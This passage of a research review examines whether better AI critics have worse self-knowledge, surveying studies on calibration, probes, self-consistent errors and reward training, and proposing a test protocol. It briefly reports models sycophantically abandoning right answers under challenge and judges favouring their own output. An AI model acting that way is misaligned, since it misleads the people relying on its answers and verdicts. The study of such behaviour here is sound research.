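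Models may also have different error signals for different kinds of task. For *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Orgad, Toker and colleagues trained probes on four small models to predict whether an answer was right. On mathematics, the AUROC for Mistral-7B-Instruct was 92% with a probe, but at most 60% when the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true. A probe trained on one task rarely beat token probabilities on another, except when the two tasks needed similar skills, such as recalling facts. If error signals are this specialised, training a model to find errors in proofs might improve its self-knowledge only about proofs. Kumaran and colleagues found that their signal carried over from trivia to judging whether one sentence follows from another, but their probe predicted the model's verdicts rather than whether its answers were correct.

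Orgad and colleagues also sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. For some kinds of error, this raised Mistral's accuracy by 30 to 40 points. The model's activity could therefore indicate a right answer that the model didn't usually give. But errors that a model repeated in at least half of its attempts were among the hardest for a probe to identify.

### Errors that a model repeats every time

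Repeated errors could produce an apparent trade-off between critique skill and self-knowledge as models improve. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 more samples all mean the same as the model's original wrong answer. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on science and trivia questions. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent ones or slightly more.

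Every method the researchers tried was worse at detecting self-consistent errors. Here are the AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on the science questions:

| Source of confidence | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 82% | 63% |
| P(True) | 76% | 63% |
| Agreement between repeated samples | 88% | 46% |
| Probe on the model's own activity | 92% | 79% |
| The same probe combined with one on a second model | 94% | 87% |

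The result for repeated sampling follows almost directly from the definition. If every sample agrees, the method assigns the highest possible confidence, so it can't rank the error below any right answer. The results for the other methods are more informative because the definition doesn't guarantee that they fail.

Suppose a small model makes 1,000 errors and a larger model makes 400, and 200 of each model's errors are self-consistent. If repeated sampling has the AUROCs in the table for both models, its overall AUROC is about 80% for the small model and 67% for the larger one. Confidence sensitivity is worse for the larger model, even though the method detects each kind of error equally well in both, because the larger model makes far fewer of the errors that are easy to detect.

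This is probably the most plausible cause of a real trade-off when confidence is measured by repeated sampling, but other changes can outweigh it. Using token probabilities, Li and Steyvers found that confidence sensitivity rose strongly with accuracy across 102 model variants. Tan and colleagues also tested solvers, so it is still unclear whether better critics miss the same flaws more consistently. On SPOT, though, o3 was more consistent in its misses than the weaker Gemini 2.5 Pro.

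Faulty answer keys could create a similar pattern, but they probably aren't the main cause. If a key is wrong, a right answer that a strong model gives every time would count as a self-consistent error. Strong models should then share many of these apparent errors, but when Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same one in only 9.6% of cases.

The low overlap also explains why a second model helps detect self-consistent errors. A probe on Qwen2.5-7B's own activity detected these errors in its answers with an AUROC of 82.5%. Adding a probe on Llama-3.1-70B's activity as it read the same answers raised the AUROC to 88%. Qwen's accuracy stayed the same, because the probes only assess answers it has already given.

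A wrong answer can also be stable inside the model. Okutomi (2026), in *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, illustrates this with a simple model of a changing internal state z:

$$z_{t+1} = Az_t + b + \eta_t, \qquad z^* = (I-A)^{-1}b$$

Here η is a small random disturbance. If A shrinks differences at each step, the state stays near z* despite the disturbances. But the equation doesn't require z* to correspond to the right answer, so a stable state can still be wrong.

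Okutomi then added small disturbances to the inputs of three open models and measured how far their internal states moved. Prompting the models to check for missing evidence and counter-considerations made the states more stable in all three. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average movement fell from 17.0 to 10.2. But the states moved about as much on questions that had produced confident mistakes as on those that had produced confident right answers. This is weak evidence about how stable the three models' own mistakes are, because the labels for those questions came from a different model, GPT-4.1-mini, and each group had only 40 questions.

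The same self-critical prompt had mixed effects on GPT-4.1-mini's answers to 532 yes-or-no questions. When the model had to answer every question, it was right on 64% and made confident mistakes on 21%. When a prompt let it decline, it answered 43% of the questions, was right on 74% of those, and made confident mistakes on 3% of all questions. When the prompt also asked it to criticise its reasoning, it answered 57%, was right on 67% of those, and made confident mistakes on 6% of all questions. Permission to decline may therefore account for most of the benefit, although the comparison is imperfect because the model answered more questions under the self-critical prompt.

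### The source of a model's competence

Two models can be equally accurate and still differ greatly in self-knowledge. *The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes experiments that varied models' abilities. The methods included using smaller models, damaging part of a model's memory, cutting its reasoning short, storing its parameters less precisely and giving it evidence to base its answers on.

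Models with similar accuracy often had very different calibration and overconfidence. They were much more overconfident when they had partial or outdated memory than when they had no relevant memory or answered from supplied evidence. Within narrow ranges of damage, models also lost much of their ability but remained highly confident.

Comparing models of similar accuracy avoids the main problem with calibration error, which is that it can fall just because accuracy rises. The results therefore count against a fixed relationship between accuracy and calibration in either direction. If accuracy determined calibration, how a model reached its accuracy wouldn't affect how well calibrated it was. The results also don't fit the simplest version of the Kruger and Dunning pattern, in which those who know least are the most overconfident.

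One possible explanation is that partial knowledge lets a model produce a specific, familiar-looking answer, while a model with no relevant knowledge has little to base its confidence on. If this also applies to critics, a model that half remembers a theorem might confidently pass a proof that misuses it, while a model that had never encountered the theorem would hesitate. This is speculation, because the study compares performance on tasks in general and doesn't measure critique skill.

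### Reasoning before stating confidence

Asking a model for its confidence at a different time can change its self-knowledge without changing its accuracy. In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale (2026) asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely they were to solve each problem, had them solve it, and then asked how likely their answer was to be right. Both confidence figures apply to the same answer, so a difference between them can't come from a difference in accuracy.

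| Model and task | Calibration error before → after solving | AUROC before → after solving |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, trivia | 20 → 19 points | 57% → 61% |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 38 → 32 points | 72% → 75% |
| GPT-5.4, logic puzzles | 48 → 29 points | 68% → 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, trivia | 7 → 8 points | 66% → 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 19 → 11 points | 50% → 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic puzzles | 34 → 47 points | 77% → 70% |

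Seeing its own solution can make a model's confidence more or less accurate, depending on the model and the task. In mathematics, Claude's forecasts didn't distinguish the problems it would solve from those it wouldn't, but its confidence after answering was a good guide to which ones it had solved. On logic puzzles, its calibration was clearly worse after it had attempted them. Its AUROC also fell, but the confidence intervals overlap. On the same puzzles, GPT-5.4's calibration improved greatly, while its AUROC barely changed. Kale also found that confidence stayed high after models gave made-up answers.

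Longer reasoning seems to increase overconfidence. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from late 2024 and early 2025 (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini) on five sets of questions. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. They became more overconfident when the researchers had them reason more, especially on questions they got wrong.

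Higher confidence in wrong answers could be a side effect of greater accuracy, as with the ideal critic. Longer reasoning may correct the mistakes the model was least sure about and leave the ones it was most sure about. A rise in overconfidence across all questions is stronger evidence, because confidence must have risen more than accuracy. But that is a change in calibration, and it doesn't show whether confidence sensitivity changed.

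Mei and colleagues then had a model look for flaws in the reasoning and state a new confidence figure without changing the answer, so accuracy stayed the same. In one example, a model had given 1961, with 75% confidence, as the year the artist Jasper Johns commissioned a work from Richard Serra. The correct year was 1969. Because the reasoning relied on rough biographical guesses, the reviewing model lowered the confidence to 20%. The review improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

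This comes close to testing whether critique helps self-knowledge, and the answer seems to depend on the model. But a prompt to look for flaws might also lower a model's confidence in all its answers, which would improve an overconfident model's calibration even if the model found no real flaws, so confidence sensitivity would be a better test.

### Rewards that ignore confidence

Much of the training that improves reasoning rewards a model for right answers, and this could directly produce a trade-off. Suppose that the model's evidence makes answer A 70% likely to be right and answer B 30%. The model gives answer A with probability q and receives a reward of 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Its expected reward is

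$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

This is highest when q is 1, so training pushes the model towards always answering A. Ordinary text-prediction training instead scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that actually came next. If A and B follow in 70% and 30% of cases, the expected score is

$$0.7\ln q + 0.3\ln(1-q)$$

which is highest when q is 0.7. The second score encourages token probabilities that match the evidence, while the first encourages certainty.

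In this example, the reward does improve accuracy. A model that gives answer A 70% of the time is right in 58% of attempts (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), while one that always gives answer A is right in 70%. But the token probability of answer A is then 100%, so the model is 30 points overconfident. Sensitivity also falls, because answers that are 60% and 95% likely to be right would both end up with a token probability of 100%. Measuring confidence by repeated sampling would have the same problem.

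Real training doesn't usually go this far, and the model's stated confidence may not match its token probabilities. Adding a reward for accurate confidence would remove the incentive to be certain, so the trade-off comes from what the reward measures. The same is true of a critic rewarded only for correct verdicts.

Mei and colleagues mention this explanation for evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which bases rewards on people's preferences, makes token probabilities less well calibrated. According to Lee, Xie and colleagues (2026) found more broadly that supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, tends to produce calibrated confidence, while three common methods of optimising for rewards or preferences (PPO, GRPO and DPO) produce overconfidence. Lee's brief summary doesn't include how accuracy changed, so we can't tell from it whether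 the overconfidence came with greater skill.

### Training and recalibrating critics

*Calibrating LLM Judges* allows a more direct comparison. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested three models as critics alongside versions of the same models that developers had fine-tuned for judging. The critics chose the better of two answers. The researchers also trained probes on each critic's activity to predict whether its verdict was right, using the Brier score. Here are the calibration errors on JudgeBench, the set of correct and subtly flawed answers that Tian and colleagues used:

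| Critic | Stated confidence: original → fine-tuned | Probe: original → fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 19 → 26 points | 12 → 14 points |
| Llama 70B | 15 → 16 points | 8 → 7 points |
| Qwen 32B | 11 → 11 points | 6 → 5 points |

Radharapu and colleagues report that the original and fine-tuned versions had different accuracy but similar calibration. These models were actual critics, so the result bears directly on the first version of the claim. The smallest model's stated confidence became clearly less accurate, as we'd expect from a trade-off. But on another set of questions with objectively right answers, fine-tuning nearly halved the 70-billion-parameter Llama's calibration error, from 13 to 7 points. Together, these results don't suggest that training critics reliably damages their calibration. They also don't include AUROC, so confidence sensitivity could have changed in either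 direction.

The probes can improve calibration without changing critique skill. They read the critic's activity but don't change its verdicts, so accuracy stays the same. On JudgeBench, the probes had lower calibration errors than the critics' stated confidence for all six critics in the table.

On RewardBench, an easier test, the same probes did worse than stated confidence for all six critics. The original Llama 8B's error was 4 points with stated confidence and 15 with the probe. The critics were right more often on this test, so their usual high confidence was closer to their accuracy, while the probes' estimates were too low. On the harder tests, the probes had an advantage because they were trained on verdicts labelled right or wrong. A fairer comparison would have used the same labels to rescale the critics' stated confidence.

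Training can also change what the model itself reports. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, sampled several answers from a model to each question and calculated how often the most common answer appeared. They converted this consistency into a confidence figure, based on how often answers with that level of consistency were right, and trained the model to state it. The table shows results for GPT-4.1-mini on new questions from the same three tests that it had trained on separately:

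| Test | Calibration error before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| University-level multiple choice | 61 → 5 points | 52% → 68% |
| School mathematics | 75 → 4 points | 53% → 76% |
| Trivia | 41 → 8 points | 75% → 83% |

Accuracy stayed very similar, so greater skill can't explain the rise in AUROC. This is strong evidence that self-knowledge can improve on its own. The starting point was unusually bad, though. An overconfident model with a calibration error of 75 points can't have been right more than 25% of the time, which is very low for this model on school mathematics. It probably had to answer without working through the problems.

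The improvement was also narrow. Steyvers and colleagues trained other versions of the model to say which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. This generally didn't improve the confidence figures they gave for single answers, and training on single answers didn't reliably help with comparisons. Training on both worked better for GPT-4.1-mini, and some of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar subjects. So a model can get better at reporting its uncertainty in one way without getting better at reporting the same uncertainty in another.

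Calibration and sensitivity can also move in opposite directions. After training on single answers from all three tests, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose from 67% to 73%, but its calibration error rose from 10 to 18 points. Even if a model learned from this method to report its consistency perfectly, it would still be highly confident in the errors it makes consistently.

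*CritiCal* uses critique to improve confidence. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare a small model's reasoning with a reference solution and explain whether its stated confidence was too high or too low. They then trained the small model on about 2,000 of these critiques. The table compares the results with the untrained model's stated confidence on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, and MATH-Perturb, a set of altered mathematics problems:

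| Model and test | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, StrategyQA | 65.1% → 69.0% | 22.6 → 17.9 points | 61% → 64% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, StrategyQA | 58.5% → 66.8% | 26.1 → 17.6 points | 56% → 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-Perturb | 37.8% → 40.0% | 60.9 → 58.8 points | 57% → 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-Perturb | 65.1% → 69.1% | 48.0 → 43.2 points | 27% → 33% |

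Accuracy and calibration improved together rather than trading off. But in every row, calibration error fell by within a point of the rise in accuracy, so the models may have stated much the same confidence as before. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the confidence figures became more informative, although greater accuracy could have contributed to that rise too. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 230 questions, so some of the changes are very small. Qwen's improvement on MATH-Perturb, for example, would be five more correct answers.

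The DeepSeek model's result on MATH-Perturb is odd, because an AUROC of 27% means it was usually more confident when it was wrong. A model that is right 65% of the time can be overconfident by at most 35 points, so a calibration error of 48 points means it also often gave low confidence to right answers. Training helped, but the model still tended to be more confident when it was wrong.

Zong and colleagues also asked models to criticise and revise their own confidence, without any training. This didn't noticeably improve accuracy, and on average it made calibration worse on factual questions and slightly better in mathematics. Over five rounds, Llama became less confident and Qwen became more confident, which suggests that self-criticism can reinforce a model's existing habits. Training on GPT-4o's critiques avoided most of these problems, but it didn't meaningfully improve calibration or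 AUROC for either model on ComparisonQA, a set of simple factual questions where accuracy hardly changed.

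## How should a dissociation be tested across tasks?

A convincing test would have a few dozen models judge the same flawed and sound work in several subjects, and would measure each model's skill as a critic on one set of items and its self-knowledge on another. None of the studies described so far does all of this. The hardest part is finding enough independent models, so the test should also include training experiments, which can show whether a model's self-knowledge changes when it becomes a better critic.

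### Four patterns

The scores in this table are invented. Self-knowledge here is metacognitive efficiency (M), the share of a critic's evidence that reaches its confidence ratings.

| Pattern | Comparison | Skill (d′) | Self-knowledge (M) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak correlation | Critics A, B, C and D | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 0.70, 0.80, 0.65, 0.75 |
| Negative correlation | Critics A, B, C and D | 1.0, 1.5, 2.0, 2.5 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 |
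| Single dissociation | One critic, before and after training to find errors | 1.0 → 2.0 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| Double dissociation | The same critic, trained to find errors | 1.0 → 2.0 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| | The same critic, trained to state its confidence instead | 1.0 → 1.0 | 0.70 → 0.90 |

Of these, a trade-off predicts only the negative correlation. The single dissociation counts against a strict trade-off, because skill doubled without any loss of self-knowledge. But it's weak evidence that skill and self-knowledge are separate abilities. A single ability could drive both scores, with M no longer changing once that ability passes a certain level. *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, a study of how people understand others' thoughts and feelings, argues more generally that a change in one score without a change in the other is neither necessary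 nor sufficient for inferring two abilities.

The double dissociation is stronger evidence. After training, one version of the critic has more skill (a higher d′) and the other has a higher M. Suppose a single ability p drove both scores, and neither score could fall when p rose. The first version's higher d′ would mean it had more p than the second, and the second version's higher M would mean it had more p than the first. These can't both be true. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* gives this proof, which holds for any rising relationship between p and the scores, straight or curved.

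The negative correlation in the table also rules out a single ability, since critic A has less skill than critic D but a higher M. So this kind of proof can't show whether two abilities vary separately or trade off. To determine that, researchers need to know what usually happens to self-knowledge when skill rises.

They also need to know which direction is better on each measure. Otherwise they need a "reversed association", in which the two scores move together in one comparison and in opposite directions in another, as *Unconscious cognition without post hoc selection artifacts* explains. Average confidence on misses is therefore a poor measure, because it rises with skill even in an ideal critic.

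Researchers who claim a dissociation often don't test whether scores on the two tasks differ significantly from each other. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning*, which includes case studies of brain-damaged patients, requires this difference as well as a deficit on one task and a normal score on the other. Suppose that training improves skill by 0.5 standard deviations and self-knowledge by 0.3, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the first change is significant, but the difference between them is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.28 if the two estimates are independent, so this result doesn't count as a dissociation.

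Claims that one model is exceptional need similar care. *Wanted* (2003) recommends t-distributions for comparing one patient with a small control group, because the group's average and spread are uncertain. If a critic's self-knowledge is 2.2 standard deviations below the average of six other critics, the usual z-test gives a p-value of 0.03, while the t-test gives about 0.10.

### Noise can hide a trade-off or create one

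A weak correlation may only mean that the measures are noisy. The reliability of a measure is the correlation between its scores on two equivalent tests of the same critics. If r is the true correlation between skill and self-knowledge, and the two measures have reliabilities R_s and R_k, the observed correlation will be about

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{R_s R_k}$$

If the measures of skill and self-knowledge each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of −0.6 shrinks to an observed −0.3. A weak correlation is therefore not evidence that skill and self-knowledge vary separately unless both measures are reliable.

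Noise can also create a correlation if the same verdicts go into both measures. Suppose a critic has a true d′ of 1.5 and a meta-d′ of 1.2, so M is 0.8. If a lucky set of items raises its measured d′ to 1.7 but its meta-d′ to only 1.25, M falls to 0.74. The opposite happens to unlucky critics, so a trade-off appears among critics that don't really differ.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, give a real example of correlation from shared data. They had critics state the probability that an answer was correct in eight kinds of task, then fitted a correction to these probabilities on one task and applied it to another. They tested whether the correction did worse when the share of correct answers differed more between the two tasks. The correlation was 0.25 when they measured this difference and the correction's outcome on separate items, but it would have been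 0.44 if the two measurements had shared labels.

### A protocol

1. Choose critics from as many model families as possible, and fix the measures and analyses in advance.
2. Have every model solve the same problems, and keep both right and wrong solutions from each.
3. Have people check the labels without knowing which model wrote each solution. They should check a random sample from every solver, plus any solution where several strong critics disagree with the answer key.
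4. Mix equal numbers of flawed and sound solutions, and tell the critics the proportion. Every critic judges every solution in a fresh conversation, with the author hidden, and states its confidence in each verdict.
5. Repeat some of the judgements with authorship shown. Put the solution in the critic's own earlier turn in one version, and name a randomly chosen author in another.
6. Split the problems into two random halves. Measure skill on one half, using only other models' solutions, and self-knowledge on the other. Then swap the halves and average the results.
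7. Give each critic a further set of solutions, with the difficulty adjusted so that every critic is right about 80% of the time. Use this set to compare confidence.
8. Before each set, ask the critic how many of its verdicts will be right.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) shows why every critic has to judge the same solutions. Two critics had AUROCs of 0.62 and 0.64 on their own programs, but 0.89 and 0.79 on a small model's programs. This gap could be mistaken for a large own-error effect, but the critics scored about as low on each other's programs as on their own, with all four AUROCs between 0.59 and 0.64. Telling the critics who had written the code had a clear effect on only one of them.

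Most measures of confidence change when a critic is right more often, so researchers need to adjust for difficulty. If every critic is right on 80% of both the flawed and the sound solutions in its own set, which gives a d′ of about 1.7, they can compare AUROC₂ directly. The critics still differ in skill, which here means their d′ on the solutions that all of them judged.

Researchers should set the difficulty using pilot items and then test the critics on new ones. Choosing items by a critic's results in the main test would let luck affect the comparison. Each set should also cover a narrow range of difficulty, because mixing easy and hard items inflates M. Even then, strong critics will face subtler errors than weak critics do, and these errors may be misleading in other ways. Giving critics of similar skill overlapping sets would help detect this.

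### The regression for own errors

Suppose that critic v judges a wrong answer i from solver g. Let p be the probability that it accepts the answer, and let own be 1 if the critic is also the solver and 0 otherwise. The critic's skill s is its d′ on other models' work, minus the average for all critics. The regression is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_v + \beta_g + u_i + (\delta + \theta s_v + w_v)\,\text{own}$$

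The terms α, β and u account for the critic's leniency and the difficulty of the errors, as in the regression by Jin and colleagues. That regression had no term linking the own-error effect to skill. Here δ is the own-error effect for a critic of average skill, and θ is how much that effect changes with each extra point of d′. The term w covers the remaining differences between critics.

If better critics are blinder to their own errors, θ should be above zero. For example, suppose δ is 1.1, θ is 0.4, and two critics would each accept 40% of comparable errors from other models. The critic whose d′ is one point above average would accept 75% of its own errors, and the critic whose d′ is one point below average would accept 57%.

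Two more terms would make the test more reliable. One would mark solutions written by models from the critic's own family, which may share its blind spots. The other would multiply the critic's skill by the solver's, in case strong critics lose more of their advantage when judging strong solvers' errors. Without this second term, the estimate of θ could include some of that loss, because strong critics are usually strong solvers too, so the errors they make themselves are a strong solver's errors.

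The own-error effect can matter even if its average is zero. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear average effect of judging one's own output, partly because some critics favoured their own work and others marked it down. If the critics that favoured their own work were also the most skilled, δ would be near zero and θ would be positive.

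The term w matters because θ depends on differences between critics. Without it, 100,000 verdicts from six critics would look like very strong evidence about θ, even though there are only six own-error effects to compare. A simpler method is to estimate the effect for each critic and then analyse those estimates. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) did this for the effects of language on confidence, using a t-test on ten coefficients, one per model. On two question sets, AUROC was higher when the question and answer were in the same language, but calibration error showed no clear change, which is a good reason to report both measures.

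Researchers should fit the same regression to right answers, to check that the effect is specific to errors.

A result near zero is informative only if the uncertainty is small. In *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026), four models accepted verified corrections to their own drafts about 80–85% of the time, roughly as often as a model that hadn't written the draft. But 85 cases were too few to rule out a difference of up to about 13 percentage points. The comparison model also came from another family and could have been stricter or more lenient in general.

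### The matching test for confidence

The test for a critic's confidence in its verdicts uses the sets with adjusted difficulty. If c is the stated confidence and P is the probability that the verdict is right, then

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = (a + \lambda s_v) + (b + \mu s_v)\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

with extra terms for the remaining differences between critics, as before. For a perfectly calibrated critic, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 1, whatever its skill. If the second bracket were 0.5, the critic would be right on only 81% of the verdicts to which it gives 95% confidence. (Confidence figures of 100% need a cap, such as 99%, because their log-odds are infinite.)

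If better critics are more overconfident in their verdicts, λ or μ should be negative. But μ depends on how widely a critic spreads its confidence figures as well as on how informative they are, so researchers should also test whether AUROC₂ falls as skill rises. AUROC₂ can be computed even for a critic that always states the same figure, for which the regression can't estimate a slope.

To test the claim about a critic's overall success, researchers need only the forecasts. Every critic is right about 80% of the time on its own set, so researchers can compare each forecast with the actual total and check whether better critics overestimate by more. A critic that always predicts 90% would overestimate by about ten points at any level of skill.

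### How many models?

There are 24 ways to rank four models. If skill and self-knowledge are unrelated, a perfect inverse ranking has a probability of 1/24. A two-sided test also counts perfect agreement, so the p-value is 2/24, or 0.083. With only four models, this test cannot reach the usual threshold of 0.05, however many questions the models answer.

For larger samples, the number of independent models needed to detect a correlation r with 80% power is approximately

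$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\text{arctanh}\,|r|}\right)^2 + 3$$

A study needs about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of −0.5, and about 85 to have the same chance of detecting one of −0.3. With 14 critics, the number that Tian and colleagues tested, the correlation would have to be about −0.69 or stronger.

Measurement noise increases the number of models needed. Suppose each critic judges 400 solutions for the skill measure and another 400 for the confidence measure, and is right 80% of the time. The standard error would be about 0.14 for d′ and 2.7 percentage points for AUROC₂. If the critics' true scores have standard deviations of 0.5 for d′ and 5 percentage points for AUROC₂, the reliabilities are about 0.92 and 0.78. A true correlation of −0.5 would then appear as −0.42, and detecting it would take about 42 models.

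Models from the same family aren't independent either, because they share training data and methods. If each family contributes m models, and two models from one family correlate ρ_s in skill and ρ_k in self-knowledge, n models are worth only about

$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho_s\rho_k}$$

If both correlations were 0.7, forty models from eight families would provide as much information as 13 to 14 independent models. That is enough to detect a correlation of about −0.7, but not a much weaker one.

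Afrin and Shihab's study shows how much this can change a conclusion. Their correlation of 0.25 came from 448 combinations of a critic and two tasks, and a test that shuffled the tasks within each critic gave a p-value of about 0.0005. But those combinations came from only eight critics and eight tasks. When they resampled whole critics and whole tasks, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.55. The correlation fell to 0.09 when the same critics judged answers from another model.

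Training experiments can get more evidence from a small number of models than correlations between existing models can. Researchers could take ten base models from different families and train one copy of each to find errors, another to state its confidence accurately, and a third on unrelated material as a control. If self-knowledge fell relative to the control in nine of the ten error-finding copies, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.02. The result would also show that the training caused the fall, which a correlation can't show.

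### Choosing the tasks

The test should include several kinds of critique, because a trade-off in mathematics might not appear elsewhere.

| Task | Flawed work | How to settle the labels | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Models' own wrong solutions | Experts mark each step | A right final answer can hide a faulty proof |
| Code | Programs that models wrote | Hidden tests and human review | Tests can pass faulty programs |
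| Factual claims | Models' false statements | Named source documents | Sources can be wrong or out of date |
| Scientific papers | Planted errors | Comparison with the original text | The original may contain other errors |
| Arguments | Planted fallacies and models' own arguments | Agreement between experts who judge independently | Experts may disagree about what counts as a flaw |

*FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) provides 713 pairs of a scientific paper and a planted error. The researchers started with 623 machine-learning papers accepted at a 2025 conference. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 listed each paper's main claims and rewrote passages to undermine them one at a time. The researchers then discarded errors that the model that wrote them considered too easy or could find itself. Only 32% of Gemini's errors and 5% of GPT-5's passed every step, including producing a readable PDF. Human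 annotators judged 53 of 59 sampled Gemini errors and 57 of 59 GPT-5 errors to be valid.

Five critics then listed up to ten suspicious passages in each paper. GPT-5's list included the planted error for 39% of papers, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did for 20%. But GPT-5 typically listed nine passages and Gemini only four. When only the top three passages counted, the figures were 19% and 16%, so most of GPT-5's lead came from listing more passages. The benchmark has no sound papers for measuring false alarms, but the unaltered originals could be used once people had checked them. Critics could judge the altered version of some papers and the original version of others, and state their confidence in each verdict.

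FLAWS is much less suitable for testing the own-error effect. A model that plants an error on purpose hasn't made a mistake, and the filtering removed errors that the model could find in its own planted text. This could make each model seem bad at finding its own errors, so Xi and colleagues had good reason to leave out models' results on their own errors when they ranked the critics. In the raw results, GPT-5 found 31% of its own planted errors and 44% of Gemini's, but every other critic also did worse on GPT-5's errors than on Gemini's.

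When a language model assigns the labels, the choice of grader can change the results. In *RAudit*, Chang and Geng (2026) challenged five models' answers to 1,000 questions about cause and effect and recorded how often each model abandoned a right answer. With GPT-4o as the grader, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 17%. When GPT-5.2 graded the same responses, Claude's rate was 33%, the third lowest. Its classification changed from "discerning" to "sycophantic", and two other models also moved to a worse category. Llama 3.3 70B's rate, by contrast, fell from 23% to 13%.

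Chang and Geng conclude that the weaker grader had hidden the problem, though the disagreement alone doesn't show which grader was right. Their study measures how models respond to criticism, not how confident they are. But if the order of the models depends on the grader, any correlation based on that order will too. A grader's errors can also differ between solvers. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, an automatic judge built on Qwen2.5-14B underestimated that model's accuracy by 20 points, while its estimates for other models ranged from 13 points too low to four points too high. People therefore need to check labels for every solver's answers.

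Calibration measured on one task may be a poor guide to calibration on another. Afrin and Shihab tested two ways of correcting confidence figures. Platt scaling adjusts both the slope and the overall level of the log-odds, while temperature scaling adjusts only the slope. Platt scaling fitted on a different task made the Brier score worse in 34% of cases, compared with 12% when fitted on 16 labelled answers from the task itself. For temperature scaling, the rates were 13% and 9%, so the method mattered as well as the source of the labels.

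Researchers should therefore estimate calibration separately for each task and check whether critics with good self-knowledge on one task tend to have it on the others. If they don't, self-knowledge may not be a general trait that critique skill could trade off against.

### What each result would support

| Result | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| The own-error effect grows with skill for wrong answers but not for right ones, in most tasks | Better critics are blinder to their own errors |
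| The preference for a critic's own work grows with skill for right and wrong answers alike | Better critics favour their own work in general |
| The own-error effect is clearly above zero and, within a narrow margin, doesn't change with skill | Critics tend to miss their own errors, whatever their skill |
| The own-error effect shrinks as skill rises | Better critics are better at seeing their own errors |
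| At equal accuracy, AUROC₂ falls as skill rises | Better critics' confidence is a worse guide to their mistakes |
| At equal accuracy, overconfidence rises with skill but AUROC₂ doesn't fall | Better critics are more overconfident, and recalibration on the same task could help |
| At equal accuracy, better critics overestimate their totals by more, but their confidence in single verdicts is no worse | Better critics are worse only at forecasting their overall success |
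| Training to find errors improves only skill, and training to state confidence improves only self-knowledge | Skill and self-knowledge can vary separately |
| Training to find errors lowers AUROC₂ at equal accuracy in nearly all base models | This kind of training damages confidence sensitivity |
| A trade-off appears in only one task | The trade-off is specific to that task |
| The direction of the result changes with the grader | None, until people have settled the labels |
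| The estimates are close to zero but have wide margins | None, because the test was too small |
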